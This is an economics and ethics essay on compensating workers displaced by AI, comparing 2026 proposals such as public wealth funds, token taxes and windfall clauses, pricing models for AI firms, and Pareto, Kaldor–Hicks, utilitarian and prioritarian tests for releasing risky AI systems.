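Nobody seems to have counted how often governments or companies have paid promised compensation in full, but there are some clear cases. British slave owners received the £20 million that Parliament voted them. When the United States abolished its tobacco quotas in 2004, it promised the quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, raised the money from tobacco companies, and paid it.

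Dockers on the American West Coast got a similar deal in 1960, when their union agreed to let employers mechanise the docks in return for about $5 million a year towards early retirement and guaranteed wages. As Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box* (2006), the union could have shut down the ports, so employers had to buy its consent. The guarantee covered only fully registered dockers, not casual workers, who were easier to replace.

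In all three cases, the people compensated either held a legal right that the government wanted to abolish or could block the change themselves. Most people who might lose from AI are in a weaker position. Freelance translators, for example, have no such right to sell and can't block the change by striking.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

Anthropic's framework proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, the framework would expand the investment accounts that the US government has begun opening for newborn children. Young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI would join first, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies. At 10%, the priority would be longer unemployment insurance, with extra payments for people who have used up their benefits. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, the framework suggests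 considering taxes on AI use, a basic income and public wealth funds, but Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of these.

Under the framework, if high unemployment lasted for years, benefits would "converge toward a common floor" instead of tracking each person's old wage. This floor would not fully compensate everyone: a customer service worker might get most of her old income back, while a software engineer would get only a fraction. Anthropic defends this partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that it becomes harder to justify paying people in proportion to what they earned years ago. A prioritarian would probably agree, but the engineer would still be worse off than before.

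Anthropic also pledged $350 million in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with $200 million for policy research and trials and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. This money may help governments choose better schemes, but it does not compensate people who lose their jobs.

OpenAI published its own ideas in April. Its main proposal, The Decoder reports, is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI admits in the same document that the gains might end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It also suggests taxing companies that replace people with machines, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*, and relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains. OpenAI's web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)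 describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

By July, OpenAI had made a more specific offer. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks about public ownership of part of the company. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*, OpenAI would donate the shares, and the two sides had not agreed on final terms. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values 5% of the company at about $42.6 billion. Split equally among 340 million Americans, that is about $125 each, and a 5% annual return would give each person about $6 a year.

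Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes other AI companies will give the government similar stakes, which would make the sums larger. But the White House was deciding at the same time when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. A government that owns part of a company profits when it approves that company's products, so the stake could make it a less careful regulator.

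A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a fund run by an independent commission. Tilo (2026) explains in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that a 5% yearly dividend could give every American more than $1,000. That is more than a hundred times the return on OpenAI's 5%, but only about a tenth of the replaced worker's loss.

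The tax would also create new losers. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a large AI company would lose part of the shares' value, and a $1,000 dividend might not make up for the loss. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism yet exists for giving the public shares in AI companies.

However, 69% of 1,690 American adults polled by the research firm Verasight supported moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, Tilo reports. Support was 64% when the question named Sanders. Such polls show that people like the principle, but they are weaker evidence that voters would accept the costs, such as a fall in the value of their pensions.

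### Taxing AI use, and pledging future profits

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez) proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model. A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Customers would pay the surcharge when they buy the service, so the money would go to the country where the model is used, wherever the servers are. In the earlier example, this would help Portugal collect money from a foreign company that replaced its translators. But the tax would raise the price of medical chatbots as well as translation software, unless the government exempted some uses.

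*Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* argues that nobody knows who will end up with the profits from AI. If competition makes AI models cheap, most of the gain might go to companies that own valuable data, and a tax on tokens would largely miss it. A general tax on profits or capital doesn't require guessing who will profit, although companies can more easily move profits abroad.

Companies could also promise to share their profits. Under a windfall clause, as Jang, in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, summarises it, AI companies commit themselves in advance to donating a large share of any extraordinary profits above a set threshold. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the clause in 2020, illustrated it with rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of world output:

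| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. If it made $300 billion, it would owe 1% of the remaining $180 billion, or $1.8 billion, about 22 cents for each person on Earth. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion, or $21 per person.

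A windfall clause is cheap for companies to sign because they pay nothing until their profits are enormous. It is therefore poor compensation for workers harmed before then, since a company that makes a loss owes nothing even if its systems replace many workers.

### Two ways of sorting the options

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, evaluates eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It judges each policy by its effects on people's welfare, resilience, agency and democratic power, by its feasibility, and by whether it would work across different scenarios. A policy could do well on all of these sensible criteria and still leave many individuals worse off.

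A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated method to assess 24 measures and favours a strategy built around a negative income tax. Such a tax pays people whose income is below a certain level, and pays them less the more they earn. Suppose it guarantees $20,000 to someone with no income and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. The replaced worker, now earning $30,000, would receive $5,000, half of what she lost. A gardener who had always earned $30,000 would also receive $5,000.

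In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI sort proposals by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income.

| Scheme | What people would have |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts, for as long as the owners want to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government |
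| Public wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government owns for them |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment, which they can direct or shut down |

Trammell and Ho include a kill switch because it would work like a strike. Workers can stop production today by staying at home, and owners of equipment with a kill switch could still stop production when robots did all the work. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risk of putting a kill switch in critical infrastructure.

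The order matters for taxes as well as for power. Shares partly solve the problem of companies reporting their profits elsewhere, because shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves, while a government can tax only the profits it can reach.

People could use a basic income to buy shares if they wanted them, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway: people may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. The second reason seems the strongest, because a person deciding whether to sell a few shares has little reason to consider how the sale affects everyone else's freedom.

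### Paying the losers or paying everyone

A scheme to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI has to identify them. Suppose a design studio closes because its customers have moved to a rival that uses AI. The designers have lost their jobs because of AI, even though their employer never bought any. If officials require strict proof, as they did in 1962, most of these workers will get nothing. If they accept any plausible claim, they will also pay people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

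The second mistake is less serious under the Pareto test, as long as the gains from AI can cover the extra cost. A government could therefore insure everyone against a fall in wages, whatever the cause. Robert Litan of Brookings has developed a related idea and sets out its costs in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. This kind of insurance still does not cover graduates who never found a job.

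Paying everyone avoids these problems but costs far more. If the United States paid all 340 million people $10,000 a year to cover a loss of that size, it would spend $3.4 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output. If AI displaced one worker in 11, as Goldman Sachs economists think possible, paying only those workers the same amount would cost about $150 billion. The government would recover much of the universal payment by taxing people who didn't need it, but the higher taxes could discourage work. A programmer whose income fell by $60,000 would still be $50,000 short.

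Anthropic recognises a tradeoff between simple, broad payments and more precise ones that are harder to run. Combining a modest payment to everyone with wage insurance for those who lose much more might work best. This would reach people whom either scheme alone would miss, though the largest losers would probably still recover only part of their losses.

### Promises that outlast the bargain

A developer or government has the most reason to promise compensation before a release, when it needs support. After the release, it has less reason to pay because it already has what it wanted.

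Even a popular, well-established scheme can lose money this way. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the full amount. The state constitution protected the fund itself but not the payments.

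Companies can also change their promises. When OpenAI began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. The nonprofit may well do better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. But the caps were meant for that case, which is also when people displaced by AI would most need the money.

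Some people expect promises to become less reliable as AI improves. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if AI replaces human labour, societies will have less incentive to care about people. Governments educate workers and keep them healthy partly because workers produce things and pay taxes. If machines produced more goods and tax revenue than workers did, a basic income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

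Trammell and Ho reply that this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports large groups whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. This is evidence for their view, but pensioners are an unusually favourable case. They vote in large numbers, they paid taxes when they were younger, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Wealthy robot owners have no similar expectation of becoming displaced workers.

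One answer is to give people shares in AI companies before the release. A worker who holds them does not have to rely on a future parliament to vote for her payments, and the shares are likely to rise most if AI takes over a lot of work. But she would need a large holding, since at a return of 5% it takes $200,000 in shares to replace $10,000 a year. If she received the shares early and they then rose tenfold, $20,000 worth would be enough, but that is still 160 times her part of OpenAI's proposed stake.

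People can also lose the shares they are given. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash. A government can forbid early sales, but then someone who loses her job can't use the shares to pay her rent. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving, and concedes that accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. Shares also carry political risk, because a government that can impose a one-time 50% tax on stock could later impose another on everybody's shares.

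### People in other countries

Most of these proposals would pay only Americans. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say the principles should be global, but a call-centre worker in Manila has no claim on an American wealth fund even if she lost her job to an American company's AI. Her government may not be able to help much either. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites.

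Taxes on AI use wouldn't solve this. If a bank in Chicago replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI model, it uses the model in the United States, so the United States would collect the tax. The Philippines would lose the jobs and the income tax from them.

If Sanders's fund paid its roughly $350 billion a year as a global dividend instead of only to Americans, each person on Earth would get about $43 a year. That would hardly matter to a graphic designer in Chicago, but it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by about 4%. A utilitarian or a prioritarian would therefore have a strong reason to prefer the global version. Delivery is possible even in poor areas, since the charity GiveDirectly has for years paid adults in Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day through their mobile phones. Winning political support is harder, because voters in the countries that could tax AI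 companies would have to agree to send most of the money abroad.

### Losses that money may not repair

Even full payment of lost wages might not leave a worker as well off as before. Rainer and Liliana Winkelmann found in 1998 that unemployment made German men much less satisfied with their lives, and that lost income explained only a small part of the effect.

A field experiment separated the effects of work and money more directly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a paid task, gave others the same cash for doing nothing, and compared both with a third group. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) reported that the work improved mental health much more than the cash did, and that about two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other things to do, so work may matter more to them than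 to most people.

People who stop working are not always unhappy, though. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in several parts of the world. The effect of not working depends on whether people chose it, whether they can get the other benefits of work elsewhere, such as from volunteering or hobbies, and what social norms and safety nets surround them.

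Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from status. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they still had no job. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment in Britain hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed. If AI made it normal not to work, the shame might fade. But the first people to lose their jobs would feel it, because most of their neighbours would still be working.

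These findings suggest that some non-monetary losses can be repaired, though cash alone may not repair them. Anthropic proposes spending part of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and other services that are short of staff, so that paid work remains available for people who want it. A former illustrator, however, might not regard a job in a care home as a replacement for her career. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation plans research into when work gives people meaning and purpose.

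Lost bargaining power is harder to repair, because people need it to keep compensation coming. Countries that live on oil offer some evidence about what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, did not find that growing dependence on oil made countries more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with a wealth fund that the public largely trusts. So it is probably easier to give people shares and legal rights while employers still need their work than to win them afterwards.

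## What each test implies for releasing and pricing an AI system

A company that has trained a powerful AI system must decide whether to release it, how fast and at what price, often before any government has arranged to compensate the people it will make worse off. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to benefit humanity, but their wording fits more than one of the tests.

### Company missions read as tests

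OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". If "all of humanity" means each person, the mission is stricter than the Pareto test, which allows some people to gain nothing. If it means humanity taken together, a large enough total gain would fulfil the mission even though the replaced workers lose 10. In its charter, OpenAI also commits to using its influence so that AGI serves "the benefit of all", which fits the first reading slightly better.

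OpenAI's leaders have since added other aims. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life". This is closer to a welfare floor, because a rich person could lose a lot and still have an excellent life. He also hopes to "maximize the good", as a utilitarian would, and to minimise "local harms", which resembles Corden's extra weight on losses. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity from AI, but a replaced worker could have that opportunity and still end up at 30.

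Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This sounds utilitarian, and "long-term" allows gains to later generations to outweigh losses today. But Anthropic explains that its status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors consider the interests of people its conduct materially affects, who would seem to include workers replaced by AI. The law permits directors to weigh these workers' losses against other interests, but doesn't require them to prevent the losses or compensate the workers.

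### What the release frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to a Kaldor–Hicks test. One of its aims is for the benefits of the company's models to "exceed their costs" for the world at large. But the policy applies only to catastrophic risks. Its capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research in areas such as weapons and AI itself. None concerns wages or who receives the gains, and none of the changes that Anthropic (2026) lists up to version 3.3 (May 2026) adds such a condition.

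OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. If 100,000 workers each lost $10,000, the losses would also total $1 billion, but they would result from thousands of employers' decisions rather than one incident.

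OpenAI leaves such losses to public policy. Its June policy agenda mentions portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and safety nets, but makes none of them a condition of release (OpenAI, 2026). Kaldor also left compensation to politicians, but that is easier to defend in an adviser than in a company that will receive some of the gains.

### How a firm with a social mission would set its price

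In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what an AI company should charge if it cares about more than profit. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In their model, one firm controls an AI that does exactly the same work as people in some occupation. Customers pay the same for either, so the price of the AI becomes the workers' wage. A lower price therefore helps customers and hurts workers.

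An ordinary monopolist follows Lerner's rule:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1/ε

Here cost means the cost of supplying one more unit of AI work, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 4, profit makes up a quarter of the price. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number, M, that reflects the firm's other aims:

(price − cost) ÷ price = M/ε

M = 1 − μ + μG + λS

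- The 1 stands for profit. If the firm has no other aim, M is 1.
- The −μ stands for efficiency. The more the firm values a dollar for the average household, compared with a dollar of profit, the closer its price comes to cost.
- The term μG stands for distribution. It raises the price if the AI competes mainly with poor households and lowers it if the AI competes mainly with rich ones.
- The term λS stands for wage losses, measured as a percentage of each worker's old pay. It always raises the price.

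G and S both shrink as the firm sells more AI per worker.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. They imagined an AI that does each occupation's work at half the cost of labour, and assumed that 4% of workers leave their occupation each year. When the firm cares about households, it gives up $1 of profit to bring the average household $2.

| Firm | Markup over cost at release | Markup in the long run |
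|---|---|---|
| Cares only about profit | About 32% | 50% |
| "Utilitarian": also values every household's dollar equally | About 15% | 20% |
| Also gives poorer households more weight | About 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid jobs | About 20% |
| Cares about profit and wage losses | Above 32%, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Has all of these aims | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |

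The "utilitarian" firm adds up money rather than well-being, so its objective is closer to the Kaldor–Hicks test than to a sum of logarithms. As workers leave the occupation, the AI faces less competition, which raises markups. But fewer workers then remain to lose wages, so the firm with all of these aims eventually lowers its markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers.

None of these firms passes the Pareto test through its price alone. If the AI costs half the old wage, only a 100% markup would keep that wage unchanged, and at that price nobody would have a reason to buy the AI. The firm would have to pay the workers. For a worker who used to earn $40,000, the model's formulas imply roughly these yearly gains and losses at release:

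| | One profit-maximising firm | One "utilitarian" firm | Three competing profit-maximising firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's new pay | $26,000 | $23,000 | $22,000 |
| Worker's loss | −$14,000 | −$17,000 | −$18,000 |
| AI firms' profit | +$16,000 | +$13,000 | +$10,000 |
| Customers' gain | +$26,000 | +$40,000 | +$46,000 |
| Total | +$28,000 | +$36,000 | +$38,000 |

A lower price increases the total gain but leaves the AI firms less money to compensate the worker. The profit-maximising monopolist could repay the worker's whole loss and keep about $2,000. The "utilitarian" firm and the three competitors couldn't repay it all, because most of the gain goes to their customers. A company that wants to compensate workers itself therefore has a reason to charge more, while a government that can tax customers has a reason to prefer the lower price.

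### Why distributional weights barely change the price

Giving extra weight to poorer households raises the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers by only 0.1 percentage points. This is partly because, at the "utilitarian" firm's price, AI does about four times as much work as people in the occupation did before. A small price cut helps everyone who buys this work, but the harm to workers depends on how much of it people still do.

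The other reason is that low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. Cashiers are in the lowest-paid 5% of occupations, yet the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, perhaps because a partner or parent earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings for AI to reduce, so protecting cashiers' wages is an ineffective way to help the poorest people. High-paid workers live more consistently in high-income households, with the average economist's at the 90th percentile, so the weights have more effect in their case and favour cheaper AI.

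The weights are also mild, making a dollar for the poorest households worth only about 1.6 times a dollar for the richest. Lehr and Restrepo took them from earlier research that inferred them from American taxes. Priority for the worse off reverses the verdict in the three-group example because every replaced worker there is poor and −1/income makes a dollar at an income of 40 worth 25 times a dollar at 200.

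Lehr and Restrepo also tried weights that differed from the average by ten times as much. This raised the markup for low-paid jobs by only about one percentage point. But taken literally, such weights imply that an extra dollar for the richest households is bad, which none of the four tests implies.

The penalty for wage losses has a larger effect because it doesn't depend on whether a worker's household is poor. Like Corden's rule, it measures loss from the worker's old position. It also ignores the cheaper goods she can buy, so it can weigh against a release that leaves her better off overall. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that people might notice a pay cut more than lower prices, or that a company might want to avoid public anger, which is a business reason rather than a moral one.

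They conclude that an AI company with a lot of market power should mostly avoid using that power, except perhaps in the first few years. They also oppose taxing the company's AI to protect workers, since its high price already protects them at customers' expense. In their model, a government that controlled only the supply of AI, and cared equally about welfare and wage losses, would at first choose a markup of 7% for the lowest-paid jobs and under 1% for the highest-paid. Both markups would later fall to zero.

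That advice has limits. The model covers only AI that is well aligned or too narrow to threaten humanity, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a dangerous system or how much to charge for it. Its cost figure includes only the cost of running the AI, so a company that charged that much would not recover the cost of training. If several companies sell similar AI, competition has already lowered the price, and worries about workers matter more. The model also leaves out the possibility of a lasting slump in spending when workers lose income.

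### When automation hurts owners too

*The AI Layoff Trap* is about such a slump. Many firms use AI and sell to the same people. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the wages it saves, but the worker then buys less from every firm, so its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven firms pay $100 for each task a worker does, and AI can do it for $30. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on these firms' products. Each task a firm automates saves it $70 but reduces spending on the seven firms' products by $35, of which that firm loses $5. Suppose also that automating a task has an extra cost, which rises steadily from near zero for the easiest tasks to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone will automate until that cost reaches $65, while the seven acting together would stop at $35.

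| | No automation | Firms act together | Each firm acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income per task | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |
| Owners' gain per task | $0 | $6.10 | $1.60 |

Going from 65% automation to 35% makes both workers and owners better off, so for them restraint is a Pareto improvement. But 35% automation is not a Pareto improvement over no automation, because workers still earn $24.50 less than they did before. The comparison also leaves out two groups that restraint could hurt. Companies that sell AI would sell less, and buyers from elsewhere in the economy would pay higher prices, because workers would spend more while the firms produced the same amount.

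The argument holds only if displaced workers lose income and owners spend a smaller share of their income on these firms' products than workers do. If workers moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. A firm without rivals would bear the whole fall in sales, so it would not automate too much. The model leaves out central banks, which could cut interest rates when spending fell. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but firms still automate too much. AI that produces more per task makes this worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others.

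Of six policies, only a tax on each automated task corrects the problem fully. In the example, the tax would be $30, which is what each automated task costs the other six firms. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits would help, but not enough. Neither a basic income nor a percentage tax on profits would change which tasks are worth automating. A basic income would support displaced workers, but it could also attract more firms, each of which would bear a smaller part of the lost sales. An agreement among some of the firms would leave the others free to automate, and each member would profit by breaking it.

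This conclusion and Lehr and Restrepo's advice not to tax AI could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because one model is about a company that sells AI and the other is about firms that use it. A monopolist's markup discourages automation much as a tax does, except that the company keeps the money. So a government needs to know how much sellers compete before it can tell whether AI is too cheap.

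### Four ways to handle the release

The three-group release could go ahead unconditionally, slowly, or with a funded transfer, or it could be called off. The slow release spreads its effects over five equal yearly steps. The incomes below are those after the change is complete, and the prioritarian test again uses −1/income.

| Rule | Owners | Other workers | Replaced workers | Pareto | Kaldor–Hicks | Utilitarian | Prioritarian |
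|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 60 | 40 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Release slowly | 260 | 66 | 30 for those who stay | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Release with a transfer of 10 | 250 | 66 | 40 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Release unconditionally | 260 | 66 | 30 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If owners can fund the transfer, no test favours refusing release, because two groups gain and nobody loses. If nobody can guarantee the transfer, the Pareto and prioritarian tests favour refusing over an unconditional release, while the utilitarian and Kaldor–Hicks tests favour release. When the transfer is available, the utilitarian test ranks release with it above release without it, but the Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require it.

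A regulator could make the owners set the money aside before the release. Five years of payments come to 50 for each replaced worker, less than an owner gains in the first year.

Compared with an immediate release, the slow release saves each replaced worker 20 over the five years but costs every other worker 12 and each owner 120. In this example the rich bear most of the cost of delay. Delaying a medical system would mainly harm patients, some of whom might die waiting.

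Waiting also helps replaced workers only slowly. At Lehr and Restrepo's rate of 4% a year, only about 18% would have moved to other work after five years. Even if everyone who moved kept an income of 40, the release would pass the prioritarian test only after about two thirds had moved, which would take nearly thirty years. A slow release therefore makes most sense when a government uses the time to set up compensation, though delay might be much more useful if it reveals dangers in the system.

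### When rivals do not wait

If a rival will release a similar system in six months, a company that holds back its own saves each replaced worker only about 5 and gives up profits it could have used for compensation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for what rivals do in their safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic may still pause, but it no longer promises to meet its industry-wide safety recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

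If one firm alone limits its automation, workers still benefit somewhat, but the firm loses money and its rivals gain. If only one of the seven firms in the layoff example cut its automation from 65% to 35%, it would lose $4.50 per task. The other six would gain $9 between them, and its own workers would gain $21. An AI seller that raised its price to protect wages would similarly lose customers to cheaper rivals, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to raise prices.

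A company can instead make promises that take effect only if others make them too. Anthropic has made some commitments like this on catastrophic risk, and could do the same for compensation. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could help countries slow frontier development together when necessary. Their aim is safety and societal resilience, but a coordinated slowdown could also give governments time to arrange compensation. To compensate for lost wages, a single government could do much of the coordination by applying the same tax or transfer requirement to every company that sells AI in its market, so that no company would lose customers by paying.

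## Catastrophic risk: judging a gamble that everyone must share

A government can tax AI owners and pay displaced workers, but nobody can compensate people whom an AI system has killed. Some researchers think that a powerful enough system might escape human control and kill everyone. Others expect it to cure most diseases. A regulator has to decide whether to allow its release before anyone knows who is right.

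Under risk, the Pareto test has two versions. A release passes the ex ante version if, before the risk resolves, it improves someone's prospects and worsens no one's. It passes the ex post version only if no one would end up worse off, whatever the outcome.

Almost any risky act fails the ex post version of the test. An ambulance rushing to a heart attack might hit a pedestrian, so the test would rule out sending it. It would also rule out a release with a one in a billion chance of disaster, whatever the benefits. A regulator who wants to approve anything therefore has to look at prospects.

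### Ten more years or none

Suppose a release would kill everyone at once with probability p and otherwise add 10 years to each life. Someone who has r years left and wants as many expected years as possible will accept it if:

(1 − p) × (r + 10) > r, or p < 10/(r + 10)

A person with 10 years left accepts any risk below 50%, because even a 49% chance of dying now leaves slightly more than 10 expected years. A person with 60 years left accepts only a risk below about 14%. Someone who does not want the extra years gains nothing from the release and accepts no risk.

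Under the ex ante Pareto test, the most reluctant person sets the limit on risk for everyone. If even one person doesn't want the extra years, no release with any risk can pass. Unlike a worker who holds out for a bigger payment, this person is not exaggerating their objection.

Adding up expected years gives a very different answer. Suppose 100 people face a 17% risk, and the extra years are worth nothing to those who don't want them.

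| Group | People | Expected years without release | With release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years left | 40 | 10 | 16.6 | +6.6 |
| 60 years left | 50 | 60 | 58.1 | −1.9 |
| 60 years left, don't want more | 10 | 60 | 49.8 | −10.2 |
| Average | | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |

The average rises by about eight months, so the release passes the aggregate welfare test, although 60 of the 100 people would reject it. Unlike a worker who loses a job and can look for another, the 60 who object can't avoid the gamble or recover from losing it.

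### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even if everyone favours a release, their agreement may be worth little. Suppose it is uncertain whether a translation system will need human checkers. Priya, a translator, would gain 10 if it does and lose 20 if it doesn't. Tom, who has invested in a firm without checkers, would lose 20 if it does and gain 10 if it doesn't. Priya is 90% sure that the system will need checkers, and Tom is 90% sure that it won't.

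Each expects to gain 7, so the release passes the ex ante Pareto test. But whatever happens, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 20. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Priya and Tom want opposite outcomes, and both favor the release only because each believes their own preferred outcome is likely. Mongin argued that the Pareto principle loses its force in such cases, because people don't share a reason for the choice.

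Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). A change must still improve everyone's prospects by their own beliefs, but there must also be a single set of probabilities, which nobody needs to hold, under which everyone affected would gain. Priya gains only if the chance that the system needs checkers is above two thirds, and Tom gains only if it is below one third. No probability satisfies both, so the release fails the test.

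This rule detects when people are betting against each other, but not when they are too optimistic. Suppose an engineer with 60 years left puts the risk of the life-extending release at 1%, while a patient with 10 years left puts it at 40%. Both favour the release, and both would gain if the risk were 1%, so the release passes the no-betting test. But if the patient is right, the engineer's expected years fall from 60 to 42.

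With Gabrielle Gayer, the same three economists also proposed a stricter rule, under which everyone must gain according to each person's beliefs. The engineer's release fails it. The rule is hard to satisfy for AI because beliefs about AI differ enormously. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collected experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction that ranged from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). They put the estimates of leading AI companies' chief executives at roughly 10% to 25%. If everyone had to gain according to Yudkowsky's estimate, no release of such a system would pass.

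### Fair chances and fair results

One premise of Harsanyi's theorem is that the moral ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this premise in 1967. Suppose a company has to test a dangerous system near one of two equally large cities, and a failure would kill the people there. The company could choose the city itself or toss a coin.

The expected number of deaths is the same either way. If disasters in the two cities would be equally bad, expected utility theory treats a coin toss between them as no better or worse than choosing directly. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both sides a fair chance. His own example was about a benefit that only one of two people could have.

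Harsanyi's defenders can answer that being picked unfairly is itself a harm, which belongs in the description of the outcome. That preserves the theorem, but it means a regulator can't rank outcomes just by looking at who lived and how well. Diamond's objection has little bearing on a disaster that would kill everybody, since nobody escapes it. It is more relevant to deciding whom a company exposes to the risk first.

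Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve went further in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) and rejected the ex ante Pareto principle itself. Suppose Lena and Omar each have a well-being of 48. A release would raise one of them to 80 and lower the other to 20, and each is equally likely to be the one who gains. The release would give each of them an expected well-being of 50, so it improves both their prospects.

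A regulator who gives priority to the worse off, for example by adding up the logarithms of people's well-being, would judge 80 and 20 a worse outcome than 48 and 48. She would refuse the release if she knew that Omar would lose, and also if she knew that Lena would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore refuse it now, since the only thing she doesn't know is which of them will lose.

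Lena and Omar could complain that she is overruling a choice both of them would make. Still, I find the argument persuasive for job losses, where a regulator can often predict that some occupation will suffer without knowing which. Someone will end up at 20, and having once had good prospects won't help that person much.

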